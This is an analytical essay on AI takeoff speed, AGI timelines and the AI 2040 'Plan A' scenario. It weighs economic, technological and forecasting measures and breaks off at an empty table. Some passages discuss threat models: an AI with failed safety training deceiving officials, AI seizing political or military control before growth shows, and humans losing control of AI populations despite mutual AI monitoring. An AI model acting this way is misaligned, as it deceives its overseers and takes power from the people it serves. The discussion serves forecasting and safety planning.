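There are also reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. Progress could then speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The economic return from extra AI systems may also rise as they improve. One commenter in the discussion thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about that.

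In his original essay, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. In his reply he raised it to between 40% and 50%, but most of that was for takeoffs close to the boundary between slow and fast. He became less inclined to expect the kind of abrupt jump that Yudkowsky's side predicts, which is what most people mean by "fast". He gave that less than a 10% chance, depending on how one defines it.

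The forecasting site Metaculus has put the same question to the public, using Christiano's wording. In April 2025, the 221 forecasters on *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018) gave slow takeoff a 57% chance. A related question by WilliamKiely (2020), *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?*, stood at 43% in October 2025, with 92 forecasters. A fast takeoff before 2050 would count as well as a slow one, because a one-year doubling would normally make output double over any four years that include it. The lower figure therefore seems to come mainly from doubt that growth will speed up so much by 2050. Both probabilities are too close to even to offer much guidance, and the first does not show how many forecasters expect a result near the boundary.

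### Losing control before growth arrives

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was the corresponding author of the AI Impacts check and later worked on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, thinks the definition measures the wrong thing. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that people should care most about the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He expects this loss to be gradual.

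Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of better AI, he argues, but each would require its own set of abilities and follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects them to come together has to explain why the abilities and the delays should match. Kokotajlo offers several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

- AI might become good at politics or war before it becomes good at most jobs.
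- A single brilliant system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction, but it would be far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
- New products need design, testing and factories, while a political or military takeover might take less time. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years.
- An AI whose safety training had failed might only need to persuade officials that the training had worked. Some respected people would probably be telling them so already.
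- Rival powers might hoard their best AI for strategic reasons and never sell it.

He also cites the history of European empires. By 1700, Europeans directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output did not start to grow rapidly until around 1850. In his view, much of the rest of the world had passed its point of no return long before economic statistics would have shown anything unusual.

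One reply disputed this history, arguing that growth had already sped up in Europe while its empires were expanding. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Even the lower rate was very fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but rough estimates suggest an increase of about 50-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported his view less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably speed up there first.

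His argument doesn't depend on the empires, though. He describes a possible future in which weaker AI has been highly profitable for years, many companies are competing, and several small disasters have frightened everyone. But adoption is slow, so AI takes control before economic growth changes. Growth later jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. Under Christiano's definition, this is a fast takeoff, even though people had years of warning.

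He also describes the opposite case, in which a government requisitions its country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI quickly outmanoeuvres its opponents, but because it is so expensive and officials have restricted it so heavily, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This takeoff counts as slow even though people lose control near the start.

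Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by how far five conditions hold before the point of no return: there are smaller failures that people can learn from, the leading AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about the risk, progress is spread among many projects, and the world has already become strange. These are closer to what a safety planner needs to know, but they are hard to measure, and a future could easily meet three of them and not the other two. Kokotajlo accepted the lack of precision and later agreed that his list was incomplete.

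According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than older kinds of product. If a company can put a new system to work throughout the economy within months, growth has time to respond before a much better system replaces it. That speed is probably realistic for software, but it is less plausible for factories, power stations, or hospitals that need permission to change how they treat patients.

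More recently, Kokotajlo has said he expects a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. He thinks world output will double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. On this view, takeoff can be slow only if weaker systems are used widely enough and long enough to double the economy first. He doesn't expect that, because he thinks superintelligence is only a few years away.

If the first one-year doubling begins in January 2031, and output grows by 3% in both 2027 and 2028, it would have to grow by about 37% in both 2029 and 2030 for the takeoff to count as slow. If the one-year doubling began in 2045 instead, the same AI systems would have much longer to spread. The definition therefore mixes takeoff speed with timelines, because whether a takeoff counts as slow depends partly on when superintelligence arrives.

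### What goes into "output"

Economists measure world output by using prices to add together things as different as haircuts, cars and software. This is a problem if AI makes some things almost free and hardly affects the rest.

In a simple example, people spend half their money on things AI can make and half on things it can't, and they always buy the two in the same proportions. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of what it did, so the same income buys 1.82 times as much. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50% of what it did, and the same income buys slightly less than twice as much. The second technical advance is a thousand times larger, but measured output is only about 10% higher than in the first case, and it doesn't double in either.

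In practice, statisticians revise the basket as people's spending changes, and consumers would buy more of whatever became cheap. That could make the effect larger or smaller than in the example, but someone still has to choose how much each thing counts. Christiano acknowledged that takeoff could be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how much value one gives to AI research compared with other intellectual work. AI companies might be making enormous progress that has not yet produced anything for customers to buy.

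New technology can also lower output for a while. Firms that adopted the steam engine and the electric dynamo had to reorganise, at a cost, before they got the full benefit. If AI follows that pattern, growth could weaken during the years when its abilities improve most, which is when the definition requires growth to rise.

The best reason to keep using output is that people can observe it. Governments already collect the figures for other purposes, and a country whose output has doubled in four years has certainly changed. No comparable statistic exists for the point of no return, which people might not recognise until after they had passed it. Output also reflects adoption, which a measure of ability alone would not capture. An AI that does brilliantly in a laboratory has not yet changed much elsewhere if no hospital, factory or ministry uses it.

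Output is more useful for recording change than for warning of it, because statisticians publish growth figures months after the events they describe. A takeoff that lasted a few weeks might end before anyone had collected the figures. AI revenue would give an earlier signal. Christiano thought slow takeoff very likely if revenue from general AI systems reached tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI became transformative, and much less certain if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions. Share prices might move earlier still, because investors pay for profits they expect. Kokotajlo agreed that the shares of AI companies are a better guide than world output, though AI that a government kept secret would show up in neither revenue nor share prices.

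Christiano also argued that growing revenue was already evidence for his view. People who expect a slow takeoff predict that revenue will keep climbing until weaker AI transforms the economy, while people who expect a fast one think it will stop climbing before then. Each time revenue passes another possible stopping point, the fast-takeoff view should lose some support. A critic answered that expecting a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money weaker systems will make. Someone can expect today's kind of AI to become as valuable as the internet and then level off, and still expect a later kind to take off suddenly. Revenue in the billions can't settle that dispute, because both sides could have predicted it. Revenue in the tens of trillions would be much harder to reconcile with the critic's position.

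### Years of technology per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, proposes measuring AI's effect on physical technology. She considers "AGI" and "superintelligence" too slippery to mark the start and end of a takeoff. She regards economic output as another important measure but thinks it adds complications her argument doesn't need.

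Her unit is one year of progress at the average pace of roughly the past twenty years, across fields such as computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields. The speed of takeoff is the number of those units of progress that the fields make in each calendar year after that.

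Cotra describes three answers. On the fast view, AI that fully automates AI research improves itself so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes in that time. The AI then takes days to months to invent technologies that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

On the slow view, AI also speeds up its own improvement, but only once machines can do the physical work of making AI as well, including building chips and chip factories. Progress is more gradual, and physical technology starts to speed up before AI can do all of a scientist's intellectual work. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, so Cotra's slow takeoff would be far shorter than Bostrom's.

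She suspects that most people who dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI hold a third view, that there will be no takeoff at all. On this view, automated science might speed up research modestly, or it might only keep progress from slowing down. People who hold this view can believe that AGI is very near and remain calm, because they don't expect it to change the physical world quickly.

The faster technology progresses, the more a lead in AI matters. A country with a six-month lead would gain nine months' worth of weapons technology if progress ran at 1.5 times the old pace. At 400 times the old pace, it would gain two centuries' worth and could probably impose its will on everyone else. Cotra reasons similarly that slowing AI down to gain an extra year or two is much more valuable if people would otherwise have to deal with the technology of 2200 almost as soon as they had met the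 technology of 2100.

Her measure avoids some of the problems with using output. A new weapon or material counts when someone invents it, whether or not anyone sells it, so a law that keeps AI out of ordinary business would distort the result less. But her measure still has a version of the basket problem. If batteries advance by fifty years and spacecraft by two, someone has to decide how much each counts. No statistical agency publishes such an index, and experts would find it hard to agree on how long human engineers would have needed for an invention they had never thought of.

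Physical technology would also give little warning of the fast takeoff Cotra describes, since it would barely advance while AI was becoming superhuman. In a note to the essay, she explains that a graph of AI's intellectual abilities would rise quickly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She chose physical technology because it better shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. People inside them might see the takeoff coming a year or more earlier.

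## Did the era of narrow AI last seventy years?

To check whether the era of narrow AI lasted seventy years, we need a date when AI began and a date when it became general. A few well-documented events could mark the beginning. The end date is disputed, because some prominent people think AGI already exists while one large panel of experts doesn't expect it for decades.

### When did AI begin?

The usual candidates for the start of the narrow AI era are 1950, 1956 and 2012. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The paper began a debate about machine intelligence and gave later researchers a goal and a test. But Turing had no program that could play the game,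 and researchers had little to show for several more years.

The Dartmouth workshop of 1956 gave the field its name and brought together several of the people who would lead it for the next two decades. By then Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written a working program, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in symbolic logic and did nothing else. It fits the definition of narrow AI very well, which is a good reason to start counting in 1956.

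In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an annual contest to label photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Over the next few years much of the field turned to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and today's language models came out of that work. Counting from 2012 therefore gives the age of the current method, although neural networks go back to the 1950s.

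Starting the count in 1950 or 1956 makes little difference. If AGI arrives in 2028, the first interval is 78 or 72 years. If the count starts in 2012, the interval is only 16 years, not much longer than a 12-year takeoff, and the contrast between the two intervals almost disappears.

The researchers at Dartmouth set out to build general AI. In their funding proposal, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Newell, Simon and Shaw called a later program the General Problem Solver. In 1970, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Minsky was still predicting that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". Later researchers used the name "narrow" for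 what these people managed to build.

The field didn't advance steadily for seventy years either. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI had not delivered what its supporters promised, and Britain cut most of its support. American defence funders also grew impatient in the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied human specialists' rules of thumb. But these systems were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people then thought anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was a "nutcase". So for long stretches of the seventy years, few people were trying to build general AI, and they had little money.

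### Who says AGI has arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. They cited language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. By this definition, a system can be an AGI and still be bad at most of what it attempts.

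Their argument is better evidence that AI had stopped being narrow by 2023 than that it had reached the level of a human professional. A model that can attempt almost any written task may still do most of them worse than a professional would. The narrow era may therefore have ended some years before AGI begins, so "seventy years of narrow AI" is shorthand for seventy years without AGI.

The next round of claims came in spring 2025, when OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use software tools as part of its reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, called o3 a "jagged AGI". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, agreed in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that the label wasn't crazy.

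They imagined a future system built like o3 but much more competent. It would be superhuman at chess, because it could download a chess engine and run it. But it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. If one customer helped it learn to use an unfamiliar software library, the next customer would have to give it the same help. Someone who looks only at results might call such a system an AGI, but someone who thinks general intelligence includes learning on the job would not.

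OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. TechSpot noted that he had already said so in March, when he also claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim.

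Neither man offered a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets that definition beside the company's own results. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. An employee who failed more than half of such workflows would usually need close supervision, though the scores alone don't show how well people would do.

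### Who denies it?

The most careful measurement of Astra comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into simple games without instructions, so it has to explore and work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games.

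*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% under standard conditions, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when its hidden reasoning between moves was also preserved. With that reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games.

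ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most work outside games lacks. The foundation had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result. But Astra's result removes one of the clearer reasons for saying that AI learns much less efficiently than people do.

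Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". He called the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, chose ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra succeeds on one or two.

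*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), by the consultancy Forrester, replied that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is a fair criticism, since nearly every human professional would fail to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize or make a discovery worthy of a Nobel, and both are on the list. But it doesn't answer Marcus's complaint about Huang, because a claim that rests on a demanding definition can at least turn out to be wrong, unlike a claim with no definition.

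Other researchers object for different reasons. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to consume the whole internet. He said it would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do on his own, but faster.

If AGI has to match professionals at roughly all cognitive tasks, the published evidence does not show that Astra qualifies. The answer is less clear under the Google DeepMind study's lower standard, which compares AI with the median human.

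### Forecasts of a later date

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is still to come. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or possibly sooner. Later in 2026 he moved his estimate to 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He had earlier said that continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning were among the unsolved problems. He has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his public dates may partly reflect that aim.

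Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder, has moved in the same direction. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after researchers used AI to produce a series of mathematical and scientific results. Legg also helped develop DeepMind's median-human definition of AGI, which makes an early date more likely.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters' central date was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires more, including a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The dates are about four years apart, though someone might reasonably call either system AGI.

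*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert expects AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) expects it in 2047. The definition is also much stricter. AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so slow progress in a single profession could delay AGI for years.

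Both dates also depend on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists is 80%. Suppose one forecaster holds both median views. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or 40%, so 2050 is not the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not.

Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some comes from different definitions. We can't tell from the forecasts how much comes from each, because Hassabis and the panel answered different questions.

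### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is a mistake to wait for AGI as if it were an event. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, which made sense as a goal because everyone could see that it had exploded and because it changed world politics almost at once. They don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to have such immediate effects. A company could announce it, and businesses and governments would have no new reason to act differently.

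They doubt that people could recognise AGI when it arrived, because each kind of definition runs into trouble:

- OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its effect on work, which depends on the world as well as on the system. AI can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society lets it run large experiments on people.
- Some researchers care about whether a system understands and reasons as people do. Nobody can observe this directly, and systems keep passing tests such as Turing's without the inner workings that the tests were supposed to detect.
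- Benchmark scores are easy to observe, but they encourage companies to train for the benchmark.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the economic effects to take decades. Electricity, computing and the internet spread slowly because companies had to build products, train staff and reorganise, and governments had to change laws. They distinguish what an AI can do from what people allow it to do. A very capable system may have little power if its owners control its access to money, machinery and other people.

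The response to Astra supports the first part of their argument. Brockman, ARC Prize and Marcus had the same test scores but disagreed about whether AGI existed, whereas nobody disputed that the first atomic bomb had gone off. Their claim about slow economic effects is harder to judge so soon after the model's release. One of their examples is already dated. In 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel. OpenAI's 2026 demonstration showed Astra booking a tennis court while it handled other jobs, though a demonstration doesn't prove that customers could rely on it.

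But a boundary can be fuzzy and still separate very different situations, as dusk separates day from night. A world in which AI can play draughts differs enormously from one in which it can do nearly any office job, even if nobody can name the day when one became the other. For most purposes, people planning for the second world don't need to know that date.

Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, would give up the word but keep the idea of a change from one situation to another. She recommends naming the specific milestone that would cause the change, such as fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, or AI that is as adaptable as people. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They admit they could be wrong to doubt recursive self-improvement, and they want early warning systems for it. They add that AGI might exist while recursive self-improvement is still far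 off, or the other way round. If they are right, a takeoff measured from AGI could include years without recursive self-improvement.

### One date moves both intervals

An unclear date for AGI matters little for the first interval. A 72-year period is still roughly seventy years long if its end is uncertain by five years either way. But that date also marks the start of the second interval, and the same uncertainty means a takeoff estimated at twelve years could take anywhere from seven to seventeen.

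The table fixes the start of AI at 1956 and superintelligence at 2040, and moves only the date of AGI:

| AGI arrives in | Who might choose this date | Years from 1956 to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence | First interval divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 67 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 2026 | Brockman | 70 | 14 | 5 |
| 2028 | Hassabis, at the early end of his latest estimate | 72 | 12 | 6 |
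| 2032 | Metaculus forecasters, for the "first general AI system" | 76 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 2035 | Hassabis in December 2025, at the late end | 79 | 5 | 15.8 |

The two intervals always add up to 84 years, so any year added to one comes out of the other. From the first row to the last, the first interval grows by 18% and the second shrinks by 71%, which makes the ratio of the first to the second four times as large. So "about seventy years" reasonably describes the first interval in every row, but "twelve years" is right for the second in only one.

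The table shouldn't be read as a set of forecasts, because someone who changes the AGI date may also have a reason to change the 2040 date for superintelligence. If AI progress were slower than expected, both would probably come later. The expert panel's 2050 date for AGI wouldn't fit in the table at all, since AGI would arrive ten years after superintelligence. But if two people disagree only about which system counts as AGI, the 2040 date should stay the same, and the whole difference between a seventeen-year takeoff and a five-year one comes from how they define AGI.

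Cotra suspects that this choice of definition already distorts the debate. People who expect AGI within a year or two, she writes, are especially likely to have a milder version of it in mind. Because they start counting from a weaker system, they overstate how long they expect the takeoff to radical superintelligence to last. A strict definition would make the takeoff look short, because an AI that had to make Nobel-quality discoveries to count as AGI would already be much of the way to superintelligence.

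The other end of the takeoff has the same problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk then declared that superintelligence had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, though he didn't say which model he meant. If Astra was the first AGI and Musk was right, the takeoff lasted about eleven weeks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. Even a correct proof would be a result in only one field, and DeepMind's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all fields.

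## Where does a twelve-year gap between AGI and superintelligence come from, and would it be slow?

The twelve years in the running example go from 2028 to 2040. Some forecasters expect AGI around 2028, including Hassabis at the early end of his range. But in the best-known scenario where superintelligence arrives in 2040, governments have deliberately held it back, and the scenario's authors think it would otherwise have come about ten years sooner.

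### A date set by treaty

That scenario is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026 and also calls Plan A. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing each other, most other countries join them, and AI then improves slowly enough for people to check that it is safe. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it. They describe Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though they do try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it, including how fast the economy would grow. In the scenario, superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040 because governments delay it.

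Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a business guide that he wrote with the help of AI, gives dates for Plan A and for the race the authors expect without a deal:

| Date | Under Plan A | In an unrestrained race |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal and pause training | |
| Early 2030 | AI research restarts under joint rules | AI fully automates coding |
| Mid 2030 | | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) |
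| Late 2030 | | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) |
| Early 2031 | | Superintelligence |
| 2035 | AI matches top experts in every field, and governments pause further gains | |
| 2040 | Governments let AI advance towards superintelligence | |

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project used "AGI" to mean TED-AI. By that definition, the gap between AGI and superintelligence in Plan A is five years, from 2035 to 2040, not twelve. To get a longer gap, one has to start counting earlier:

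| Start of the count | Year | Years until 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research, in Kokotajlo's own median forecast | End of 2028 | 11 to 12 |
| The US and China make their deal | 2029 | 11 |
| AI would have fully automated AI research without the deal | 2030 | 10 |
| AI matches top experts in every field | 2035 | 5 |

Only the first row gives a gap close to twelve years, and its two dates rest on different assumptions. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gave Luisa Rodriguez 2028 as his own estimate of when AI takeoff will happen. The 2040 date assumes a treaty that he thinks governments probably won't sign, so the gap between the dates isn't his forecast of how long takeoff will last.

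A weaker definition of AGI could also stretch the gap to twelve years. Under Plan A, AI moves through the range of human ability between 2030 and 2035, but it is already the biggest issue in the 2028 American election. If AI matched the median person at most cognitive tasks that year, the gap would be exactly twelve years under the Google DeepMind study's definition of AGI.

The gap between AGI and superintelligence, or takeoff duration, is also different from the delay, which is how much later the same milestone arrives in one future than in another. A treaty that held back both AGI and superintelligence by ten years would delay superintelligence without lengthening the takeoff. The AI Futures Project says that Plan A postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a delay of ten years, or about nine if measured from early 2031, when superintelligence arrives in the race timeline. Plan A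 also lengthens the takeoff, because it holds back superintelligence by more than AGI. TED-AI moves from late 2030 to 2035, and superintelligence from early 2031 to 2040.

### How firm are 2030 and 2040?

The authors chose 2030 as the date for the race partly to cover a range of possibilities. Hamamoto explains that when the group began writing, Thomas Larsen, the lead author, thought there was a roughly even chance of AI progress being at least that fast. The group based the date in *AI 2027*, its earlier scenario, on Kokotajlo's estimate in the same way. The authors disagree about timelines, and Kokotajlo expects progress to be somewhat faster than in Plan A.

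The date for superintelligence is even less firm. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the intelligence explosion starts in 2040 "just for narrative flow". By then, people trust well-tested AIs with the most dangerous decisions, so Alexander sees much less harm in waiting. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, he would let them wait. With TED-AI in 2035, the gap would be 65 years, which is a slow takeoff by any definition based on years. Kokotajlo likewise told Rodriguez that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had found a way to make superintelligence safe.

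Alexander also gives several reasons not to wait too long before that point. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that had hidden about 1.5% of its own country's AI chips might get a dangerous lead after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a small laboratory might eventually train a dangerous AI. He concludes that the agreement should achieve its aims within a decade or two. The length of the gap is therefore a compromise between the time safety research needs and the time a treaty is likely to last.

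Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve drafts of the plan, recommended taking out all the dates because he thought people would fixate on 2040 and ignore the details. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, arguing that a scenario needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. Dates let readers check whether the steps fit together, but someone who remembers only the title could easily take 2040 for a forecast.

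The authors don't think Plan A is likely. The five who gave estimates put its chance between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto, and the interview with Kokotajlo gives 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's post, someone involved in the project's modelling put the chance that the deal would dissolve or become much weaker before 2040 at about 50%. If the 3% to 15% refers to governments adopting the plan, the chance that they adopt it and keep it largely intact until 2040 is about 2% to 8%. These are rough guesses, and a weakened deal could still cause some delay, but the estimates show that a five-year gap is far from what the authors expect.

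### How much of the gap is technical?

*A short summary of AI 2040* includes a passage from the scenario that puts TED-AI and superintelligence only two months apart without a treaty. Under Plan A they are sixty months apart, so on the scenario's assumptions, about 58 of those months come from the decision to wait.

The race timeline also gives a rough idea of how much research those two months contain. When TED-AI arrives, AI software research is running at 250 times today's speed, and by the time superintelligence arrives it is running at 10,000 times. The formula used earlier for the AI Futures Project's ladder of AI researchers can be turned round to find H, the number of years the same research would take at today's speed. If the speed-up grows exponentially as the work gets done, then

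H = (2/12) × ln(10,000/250) / (1/250 − 1/10,000) ≈ 158

So the two months would contain almost 160 years of research at today's pace, with an average speed-up of about 950.

Without a treaty, a twelve-year gap would require a much smaller speed-up or much more research. If the estimate of 158 years' work is right, AI could speed up research by only about thirteen times on average. If the speed-up of 950 is right, the research would have to amount to more than 11,000 years' work at today's pace. The project's 2025 forecast used 95 years for a similar step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, which would take twelve years with a speed-up of about eight.

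An eightfold or thirteenfold speed-up isn't absurd. The project expects a fivefold speed-up when AI first automates coding, and experiments that take a fixed amount of time could keep later gains much smaller than it assumes. But nobody has measured how much research remains between the best human experts and superintelligence, so there is no direct evidence for either the two months or the twelve years.

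Eli Lifland, another of the authors, has estimated how far government policy alone could change the length of takeoff. He counts from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over the world, and assumes that each policy starts in early 2029:

| Policy | Lifland's median length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | About 1 year |
| The leading company slows down voluntarily | About 1.1 years |
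| The US regulates its own companies | About 1.5 years |
| The US sabotages China's AI programme | About 2 to 3 years |
| Plan A's treaty | About 6 years |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Still, he is very worried about fast takeoff and also thinks a takeoff of several years is possible. If Plan A succeeded and takeoff lasted six years, that would not be evidence that he was wrong to expect one year in a race.

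A long pause might also make the last step faster than it would have been without one. Kokotajlo points out that the world's supply of computing power would keep growing during an agreement. If the agreement broke down and companies resumed racing, they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A therefore includes measures to destroy the new data centres if that happens.

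Mitchell Porter, a reader of Mowshowitz's post, thinks such a long gap could not last. He argues that fourteen years of rapid progress, from 2026 to 2040, with millions of AIs at the level of top human experts, would produce superintelligence long before the end. The person involved in the project's modelling replied by asking who would build it, since inspectors would watch research in legal data centres and a secret group would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal. The project estimated a 10% chance that such a group could reach TED-AI undetected before 2040.

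Porter answered that he was thinking less of secret human projects than of people losing control of a population of very intelligent AIs, which he expects to happen whatever the regulations. The 10% estimate doesn't cover that risk, because it concerns what people might hide from other people. Plan A relies on AIs from different companies watching one another, secure data centres, and experts constantly trying to break the defences. It is much less certain that those precautions would hold for five years than that inspectors could find a large data centre.

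In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter favoured a longer delay through strict limits on the supply of AI chips, which they thought might add fifteen to thirty years in many possible futures. That figure is also a length of delay, so if the limits kept AI below human level for most of that time, AGI would come late too, and the gap between AGI and superintelligence could still be short.

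### Forecasts without a treaty

Forecasters in earlier decades often expected a gap of about twelve years or longer. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and, sixteen years later in 2045, a "Singularity" when machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked the experts to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to say how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2022, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about machines becoming vastly better than humans at all professions. The medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

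Neither survey asked when the chance of superintelligence would reach 50%, so any single figure depends on an assumption about how that chance grows between two and 30 years after AGI. If it grows by the same amount each year, the Müller and Bostrom answers imply a 50% chance after about 19 years. If it grows by the same amount each time the wait doubles, the figure is about 11 years. For the AI Impacts survey, the same two methods give about 24 and 17 years. Twelve years would have been an ordinary, slightly short guess for these researchers.

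But they were answering before today's AI systems existed, and a survey about the years after AGI tests opinion more than knowledge. More recent forecasts that model AI research in detail are much shorter:

| Forecast | Start | End | Gap | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
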